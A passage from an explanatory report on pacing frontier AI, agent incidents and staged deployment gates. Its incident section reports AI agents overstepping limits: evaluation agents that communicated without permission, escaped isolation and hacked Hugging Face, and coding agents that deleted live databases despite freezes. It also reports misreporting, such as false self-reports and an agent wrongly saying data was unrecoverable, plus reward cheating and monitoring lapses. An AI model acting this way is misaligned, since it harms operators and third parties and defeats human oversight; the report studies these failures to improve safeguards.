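The AI Futures estimate of two or three days also leaves out any safety that Anthropic gained. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, for example, that protection could be valuable even if the model arrives on almost the same date. Nobody outside the company can say how much security or alignment improved, because Anthropic has published no before-and-after measurements. Lifland's group also wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible while governments negotiate, so it was never likely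 to be satisfied with six weeks.

The delay might not have changed Anthropic's plans. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on the later stages of their training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably reveal a fake pause because it would be so damaging if discovered. Neither had evidence. An outside evaluator could check by comparing the company's plans for its computing power before and after the decision.

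Anthropic is also trying a smaller measure that may have a larger effect than the pretraining delay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into making later models more capable. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately and found that AI would far surpass people 37 days later than it otherwise would. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new frontier model, whereas the pretraining delay happens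 once. But researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is usually only slightly worse.

### Were there tests to pass?

A delay is most useful as a safety check if the company states in advance the conditions for ending it. The five cases are mixed by that standard.

OpenAI had defined Critical before it tested Astra, so the rule that started the delay was a real constraint. The rule that ended the delay was looser, because OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has disclosed which kinds of test GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but the score it needed isn't public. A rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one would be easy for outsiders to check if the company published both scores, but it would also let the company never make progress on a problem it hadn't solved.

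Anthropic's recent measures depend more on time. Its pretraining delay has a minimum length, after which the company will decide whether it is satisfied. The 14-day wait ends regardless of what anyone has learned. Waiting can help researchers discover problems, but it works as a gate only if a serious enough problem would extend it. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new frontier models is closer to a gate, since it is supposed to last until the company's filters against misuse improve, though "improve" is vague. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the same distinction in August. In her view, pacing means that a developer takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, which a fixed delay doesn't guarantee.

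Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI and now helps run a nonprofit that develops AI standards, welcomed the companies' temporary slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that they were still "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He wants predictable pacing that outsiders can verify. He also thought the companies still lacked the serious preventative controls they were supposed to be building with the extra time.

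Companies attributed these delays to concerns about hacking, misuse, stolen weights, and single models that exceed their permissions or hide what they have done. None of their reasons was about groups of agents. The delays are therefore evidence about pacing, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a company should get one agent working well before it connects several. The two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed are the most relevant to that question, because an agent that reports its own work falsely will mislead every agent it works with. But OpenAI has not described any test of whether other agents would have caught the false reports.

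### Did the companies lose ground?

Delaying the first Claude probably did hurt Anthropic commercially. Amodei said that the delay had "real commercial consequences", and ChatGPT became a household name while Claude was still unavailable. He also claims more generally that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this only in part, arguing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own short-term expense, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has the choice forced on it by outside pressure.

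Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue has a half-life of twelve weeks. At that rate, a finished model that waits 27 days would launch with about a fifth less share. As a rough estimate for Astra, this is more likely to be too high than too low, because Astra was still improving during those weeks and may not have been ready to launch on 7 August.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it was postponing its pretraining, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had gone public only eleven days earlier, and new shares can move that much for many reasons, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay helped. It is slightly better evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm.

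A leading developer can hold back a model for weeks, or cancel one, and remain a leading developer. Anthropic's stock market debut was the largest on record, four years after it let OpenAI release first. But these delays were all short compared with what the safety problems might require, and both companies had other strong models to sell in 2026. No developer has yet held back its only competitive model for a year. Models of AI races suggest that the pressure to release would be greatest in that case, and Anthropic had the same case in mind when it dropped its promise to pause.

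## Incidents in which agents ran ahead of monitoring

A developer that delays a model is acting on a risk it already knows about. Incidents show what can happen when nobody acts in time. The useful questions about each one are which safeguard was missing, whether the operator knew it was missing, whether haste or rivalry was the reason, and whether simple-first deployment would have prevented the incident.

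### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they cooperated, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's systems.

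OpenAI had several warnings. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicated and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how serious it was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
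| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff fixed the flaws they had found, and evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | The agents began cooperating again and broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led to an investigation | It traced the attack to its own agents and said so publicly |

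OpenAI clearly considered isolation necessary for these tests, but the isolation wasn't working, so by the definition used here the agents were in use too early. Whether OpenAI knew this depends on whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's. A team had seen the problem in May, but in July the company believed it had fixed it.

The account of the early warnings comes from OpenAI and advisers it worked with. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

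OpenAI also did not monitor these evaluations with its software for checking models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which it already used on many large training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim refers to the system in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the version available in early July might have missed more. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the evaluation on 27 June.

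OpenAI had switched off many of its usual protections to see what the models could do. It later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems during these tests. Leaving those out makes some sense if they would hide what a model can do. That reason applies much less to monitoring, which can be done without changing how an agent behaves.

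OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff traced the alert to real, unapproved activity and still let the agents run. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the agents if the alert counted as serious enough.

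OpenAI's two-week training pause also contributed to the delay of Astra. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The safeguards increase the computing power needed for parts of training by about 20% on average.

### Harm before release

A delayed release would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. Longer testing before a launch could even increase the danger if the tests are badly contained, because the agents would spend more time where they can do harm.

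The incident also complicates the idea of starting with single agents. OpenAI trains some of its models to share work with other agents, and it believes that this training led them to cooperate on tasks they were supposed to do alone. In a training run that contributed to the research model, unapproved communication became more common over time. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but agents may also have learned to cooperate because it helped them earn rewards. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer could train otherwise identical models with and without multi-agent tasks and compare how often they cooperate without permission.

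If OpenAI is right, agents can form a group where the operator intended them to work singly, and an operator can't hold back a multi-agent system it doesn't know it has. This could happen at the furniture maker if its purchasing agent began acting on notes that a sales agent had left in a shared folder. It is much less likely there than it was at OpenAI, whose agents had enormous computing budgets, fewer safeguards and some tasks that may have been impossible.

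Simple-first deployment might still have helped OpenAI, depending on what the single agents had to demonstrate. OpenAI identified four kinds of misbehaviour behind the incident: cheating to earn rewards, refusing to give up on seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The first two can appear in an agent working alone. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI might therefore have removed much of the motive for the attack by requiring each agent to show that it would stop safely when stuck, before giving it such tasks and so much computing power.

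Tests of isolated agents would not have shown how readily agents accept goals from one another. At least one agent had doubts about attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

Organisations deploying agents have had simpler failures. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had imposed a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent could still delete the data, so the freeze depended on it following instructions.

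Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company started separating test databases from live ones that weekend, according to a post by Masad that NDTV reproduced. Lemkin had known he was experimenting with an imperfect tool, but not that it would ignore the freeze. He recovered the data, although the agent had told him that he couldn't.

A similar failure occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring the agent but could not stop it, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

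In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives an account of the incident from Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, that gave it control of everything in the PocketOS account. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but the method the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to that method too.

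heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that PocketOS said it would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. So the company thought it had limited the agent to a test environment, and it had a person watching. Neither safeguard worked, because the agent's access was not actually limited and the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to react.

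In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. The agent deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, which led to a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An unnamed senior employee called this and a second outage "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed the first on an engineer's misconfigured access, not on AI, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It denied that the second event affected its cloud service.

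The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but Amazon's engineers had given those permissions to an agent. Under both explanations, the missing safeguards were limited permissions and a second person's approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Waiting to grant access might have prevented all three incidents, but waiting to connect several agents would not have, because each incident involved a single agent. Replit's agent could have worked on a copy of the database until it had shown that it respected a freeze. But PocketOS's agent was already supposed to be working in a test environment, so a rule about when to grant more access would have helped only if the company had also checked what the agent could already reach.

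### Was anyone in a hurry?

There is little evidence that rivalry caused any of these incidents. In its account, OpenAI doesn't attribute the missing monitoring to a competitor or a deadline. Competition is a plausible reason, because monitoring takes computing power that a company racing its rivals would rather use for research. But OpenAI was already using monitoring elsewhere, and it may have thought that a test environment was safe enough without it.

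OpenAI resumed evaluations within days of the July outage, believing it had solved the problem. In hindsight, the decision looks hasty. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in August that the company was now "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. This suggests that working quickly had weakened security somewhat, but even a company without rivals has to choose between speed and security. Better evidence of whether competition played a part may emerge from the Alabama attorney general's investigation, which could obtain internal messages about why the company resumed.

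In his post about the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it". Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers, but the route that deleted data immediately was an old one built for engineers' scripts. Railway appears to have left an old weakness in place while its customers began using agents, rather than rushed out an unfinished product. Competition might explain why Railway promoted agents before fixing the weakness, but Railway might also have failed to notice it.

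Amazon came closest to acknowledging that it had used AI before its safeguards were ready. In March 2026, an internal Amazon note about outages on its shopping site listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon later said that only one of the outages it reviewed involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Even if the safeguards were incomplete, the note doesn't establish whether Amazon was using AI to beat rivals, cut costs or just experiment.

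### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can't show how often agents fail. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker's help, but nobody knows how many deployments they came from. The failure rate would be nearly one in five if there were 1,000 deployments and about one in 53,000 if there were ten million. Cyera also sells security software, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

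Many failures also never become public. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident when Reuters uncovered it in September. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed only after the attack on Hugging Face that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Reported incidents may therefore rise because companies are more willing to disclose them, even if agents are no more dangerous than before.

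Failures that become public tend to be dramatic. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, for example, describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season of a television show. Small errors that an agent repeats for months rarely make headlines, though they could do more damage in total.

Incident databases often repeat early news stories, including their mistakes. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway says it recovered everything. Counting PocketOS as a permanent loss would overstate the harm, but the incident still belongs in the count because it disrupted car rental companies for 30 hours.

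Motives are harder still to establish. Companies explain an incident after the damage is done, when they may face lawsuits and have reason to call the failure unforeseeable. Their critics judge with hindsight. The agent's own explanation is also unreliable, because a language model can generate a convincing confession that may not reflect why it acted. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and PocketOS's listed the rules it had broken. To show that competition was responsible, investigators would need records from before the incident, such as a manager's written decision to skip a safeguard because a rival was about to launch.

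## Rules for expanding an agent deployment step by step

Operators can try to avoid such incidents by starting small and expanding only when the evidence supports it. Governments, researchers and developers have published similar advice, but they say much less about how much evidence is enough.

### What governments and researchers recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026, produced by six cyber agencies, gives the most cautious advice. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. An organisation that deploys an agent should permit only a few actions at first, add more in increments, keep evaluating the agent, and revoke access if it fails. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk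 containment" before efficiency.

The agencies also warn that current evaluations miss important security problems, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They still want organisations to base each expansion on these evaluations. Even a weak test can expose a bad agent, and being able to reverse an expansion limits the harm when a bad agent passes.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how much it decides for itself. An operator can expand either. The furniture maker could let its purchasing agent order from three suppliers without approval, or let it use any supplier while a person approves each order. If the company made both changes at once and errors rose, it would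 struggle to tell which change had caused them.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, which might look like this for the purchasing agent:

| Level | What happens at the furniture maker |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | An employee approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | An employee approves each order and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | An employee approves only orders above $5,000 |
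| Agent operates, human observes | The agent places every order, and an employee audits them later |

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose a similar progression from "assisted" agents, which only make recommendations, through collaboration and supervised autonomy to "governed autonomy", where agents work more independently within limits that people can audit. They argue that an agent should move up because it has demonstrated reliability, not because someone assumes it is ready. An operator using such a scale still has to decide how reliable an agent must be to take the next step.

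### One agent or several

Developers also advise starting simply, for more practical reasons. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) recommends the simplest design that works, which may be a fixed workflow or a single request to a model. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent before adding others. Extra agents add cost and delay and make a system harder to test and maintain. OpenAI suggests dividing the work among several agents when one agent can't follow complicated instructions or keeps choosing the wrong tool.

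OpenAI suggests adding agents when a single agent struggles, whereas simple-first deployment adds them once a single agent has proved reliable. The furniture maker can follow both rules by giving the purchasing agent only work it does well, and later adding a payment agent for work the purchasing agent never handled. The rules conflict if the furniture maker adds agents because the purchasing agent still fails on its own.

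A single agent isn't always safer than several. IMDA points out that with several specialised agents, an operator can set each one's tools and permissions separately. If one agent both orders goods and pays for them, an attacker who takes it over can do both. The cyber agencies also recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. A sensible simple-first rule would therefore consider permissions and task length as well as the number of agents, since a single agent with access to everything can still be unsafe.

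### Where one organisation's controls stop

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the rules that all the agents' operators share:

- Singular governance. One organisation governs every agent, as the furniture maker does with its purchasing, checking and payment agents.
- Federated governance. Several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. The purchasing agent might negotiate with suppliers' sales agents in an online marketplace whose terms bind everyone.
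- Open environments. No authority covers all the agents. The purchasing agent might deal with any sales agent it finds on the internet.

Singular governance is the only arrangement under which the furniture maker can test the whole system, read all the logs and shut everything down. In the marketplace, it can't inspect or stop a supplier's agent, so it needs the marketplace to provide shared records, verified identities and a way to settle disputes. On the open internet, it can restrict its own agent and treat every other agent as untrusted, but has little control beyond that.

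Mistakes also become harder to reverse. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a manager authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent has been negotiating for several days and checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have checked its authority again before committing, and the marketplace could have allowed a cooling-off period.

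An organisation can leave singular governance without noticing. If a company tests its refund agent with human customers and some of them later send their own agents to ask for refunds, the company's agent is now part of a multi-agent system that the company doesn't control. The agent's good record with people may no longer reliably predict how it will perform.

### How many clean trials are enough?

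Suppose that an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks, and that each task is independent. The chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty runs of *n* tasks would have no failures.

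| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 500 | About 0.6% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The furniture maker could therefore pass its gate of 1,000 orders without a serious error and still have a true rate of up to about three serious errors per thousand. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 orders without a serious error. At 20 orders per working day, that takes 150 working days, or roughly seven months. A large retailer might process that many orders in a day, but they would be a poor sample of the orders it receives over a year.

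The number of trials needed depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose the payment agent will handle 1,000 invoices a month, a bad payment could lose $5,000, and the company can accept an average loss of $1,000 a month. It can then tolerate one failure in 5,000 payments, and showing that the agent is this reliable takes about 15,000 trials without a failure. If the company limits the possible loss to $500 per payment, it can tolerate one failure in 500, and about 1,500 such trials are enough. This supports the agencies' emphasis on reversibility, because an operator needs less proof of reliability when each failure does less damage.

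A gate that allows no failures will also reject many good agents. If the standard is one failure in 1,000 tasks, an agent that fails once in 3,000 fails a third as often as the standard allows, but it has a 37% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. The operator could instead allow one failure and require about 4,700 trials, which would give the same 95% bound on the failure rate.

A deployer should decide how it will respond to failures before the trials begin. If it restarts the count after every failure without fixing anything, a bad agent will eventually pass. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 in a row without failing, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

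### Utah's prescription pilots

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised a pilot in which its AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. Nolla's system may be simpler than most agents, but the pilot is a good example of gates in use. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
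- In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks, the AI issues prescriptions directly. A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. This gate is stronger than most of the developers' gates described earlier because it has numerical targets and the company can't waive them by itself.

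These samples are too small to rule out rare serious harms, however. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it is about 0.6%, which would be a terrible rate for an acne treatment. Suppose, as an invented figure, that physicians' acne prescriptions cause serious harm once in 10,000 cases. An AI ten times as dangerous would still have a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without causing serious harm.

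Even those bounds don't apply to the AI alone in the first stage, since physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. The rate at which physicians agree with the AI is more useful at that stage. But if they disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. The reason for each disagreement also matters a great deal. A physician might have preferred a slightly stronger cream, or might have noticed that the patient was pregnant and shouldn't use the drug at all.

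The monthly sample could also miss many bad prescriptions. If 10 out of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were bad, a 10% sample would miss all 10 about 35% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect would catch some of those the sample missed, but only if patients noticed the harm and reported it.

Nolla's gates can therefore catch an AI that is clearly bad, but they can't show that a good one is as safe as a physician. That may be acceptable for acne, which the company chose partly because treatment is low-risk and well understood. Passing these gates would be a poor basis for letting the same system prescribe heart drugs.

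Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, began in January 2026 and lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. Physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Counting each class separately is a good idea because a clean record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the rule differently, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 after the fact.

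The Doctronic pilot was still in its first stage when its results for the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the AI generally agreed with physicians, but that the sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic. Utah has since started an independent review. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board had recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Even with a numerical gate, people can disagree about whether a trial should be running at all.

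### Why a clean record can mislead

A record can look clean because nobody noticed the failures. If reviewers catch only a fraction *d* of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 3/(*nd*). In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. With reviewers that inattentive, 3,000 apparently clean orders would show only that the failure rate was below about 0.7%. Operators can estimate *d* by planting errors, as Reid and colleagues recommend. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, because a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading it.

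Trials are also rarely independent. A hundred orders for the same screws from the same supplier are close to being one trial repeated a hundred times. Suppose the furniture maker has 3,000 clean orders, 100 from each of 30 suppliers, and outcomes for the same supplier have a correlation of 0.1. By the same formula that applies to models with shared errors, these are worth only

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

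independent orders, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The company would learn more from fewer orders that covered more suppliers, currencies and unusual requests.

An agent can handle any number of ordinary orders correctly and still be vulnerable to attack. It might fail on only one message in a million, but an attacker can search for that message and then send it every day. Operators need people to attack the agent deliberately, and permissions that limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

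### When the system changes

A new model may fail on tasks that its predecessor handled well, so an old record can become out of date. If a new version arrived every twelve weeks and the furniture maker restarted its count each time, it would need 50 orders per working day to reach 3,000 before the next one. At 20 a day, it would complete only 1,200, which is enough to pass its own gate of 1,000 but not to show a failure rate below one in a thousand.

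The company could instead keep the old version in use while it reruns saved orders through the new one, which might take hours instead of months. It could then give the new version a small share of real orders and switch back if errors rose. The cyber agencies recommend being able to return to a version known to work. But saved orders can't show how suppliers would react to different decisions, so some live testing is still necessary. IMDA recommends formal procedures for managing changes because even small ones can have large effects, especially in complex systems.

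An agent's surroundings can change even if the agent doesn't. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens of agents that use different strategies. They suggest updating the tests regularly and measuring whether the agent's own behaviour has drifted from an earlier baseline.

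Passing a gate can change the work an agent does. If the purchasing agent is allowed to place larger orders because it did well on small ones, its record contains no evidence about large ones. The furniture maker could first do a parallel run, in which employees decide on large orders as usual and the agent only records what it would have done. This is safe and provides evidence about the harder task. But employees can be wrong too, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the agent is right. And because suppliers never see the agent's decisions, a parallel run can't show how well it would negotiate.

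The same problem arises when the operator connects a second agent, because trials of a single agent can't reveal failures in how agents interact. The count should start again for the whole group. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a simulation with a few agents and a limited range of actions, then gradually making the simulation more realistic.

After those tests, the furniture maker could let the group of agents pay invoices of up to $100 from a few trusted suppliers. A small limit keeps mistakes affordable while the company builds a record of real payments. Small losses can still add up before anyone notices, so the company should also cap the agents' total daily spending.

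### Comparing staged with immediate deployment

The six cyber agencies don't support their advice with a comparison of staged and immediate deployment. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their framework with an email agent, but say the example is not an empirical evaluation. There are strong reasons to deploy in stages where early failures are visible and reversible, but reasoning alone can't show how many failures staging prevents or whether it is worth the delay.

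A company with many similar branches could test what staged expansion achieves by giving them all the same agent, then expanding its autonomy in stages at a random half and granting full autonomy at once at the others. The staged branches would have fewer failures at first simply because the agent did less, so the company would have to count failures per thousand tasks as well as total losses, and keep counting after every branch had reached full autonomy. If the staged branches then had a lower failure rate, the company would have learned something useful during the earlier stages, but if the rates were the same, the stages would only have limited the damage while they lasted.

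Such a trial would be unethical if immediate deployment could seriously hurt people, but operators can still check whether passing a gate predicts how an agent performs afterward. They can compare its failure rate before and after each expansion, using planted errors to adjust for how closely people were watching. Nolla could have physicians review a random sample of prescriptions from all three stages without telling them which stage each came from. If the physicians disagreed with the AI more often in the less supervised stages, the earlier results would have been a poor guide to its later performance.

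## Agreements and laws meant to slow all competitors together

A company that holds back an agent until it passes a check may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Many people who want AI to slow down therefore want rules or agreements that apply to every competitor at once.

In the refund game from the section on race models, each firm releases early because a head start gains it 30 points of market share, while its early failures lose it only 15. An agreement or law could encourage firms to wait in three ways. It could reduce the gain from releasing first, for example by barring every firm from releasing until its monitoring works. It could make firms pay for the harm their failures do to others. Or it could let each firm see what its rivals are doing. That information alone would not change the firms' decisions in the refund game, but it can help when firms would wait if their rivals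 also waited, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

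According to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), the statement had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the request. In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed.

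Signing was easy for the companies because the letter commits them to nothing. The letter is more useful as evidence of what insiders believe. The signatories wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they are well placed to know. But they were describing the pace of AI research, not decisions such as connecting a payment agent before its approval step works.

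Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two firms in the refund game. If so, an agreement to slow down would need penalties, because every company would gain by breaking it. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects that description in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Irving thinks the danger is now so great that a company should stop even if its rivals don't, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the next. If he is right, one company could start a slowdown without any agreement.

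### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
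- Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Embedded evaluators would change what rivals and governments can see, and the two kinds of coordination would reduce the reward for getting ahead. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

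Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes skeptically that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. This is a good objection, because an evaluator who finds that a developer has broken its promises can embarrass the developer, but cheating stays profitable unless somebody else responds.

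Amodei's second essay, in November, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that developers would have to assess models when training or internal use begins, and that the government could block a training run as well as a release.

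Amodei had considered pacing AI development with a cap on the computing power that developers may use for capabilities research, but now prefers capability thresholds, which a developer could not pass until it had matching safeguards. Unlike a cap, which would slow careful and careless developers equally, thresholds would let a developer move faster by making its models safer.

The speed limit would require developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would make AI that far surpasses people arrive 126 days later.

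Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the thresholds resemble Amodei's. But as Parekh notes, OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, so each company could end up judging itself.

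### The White House Accord

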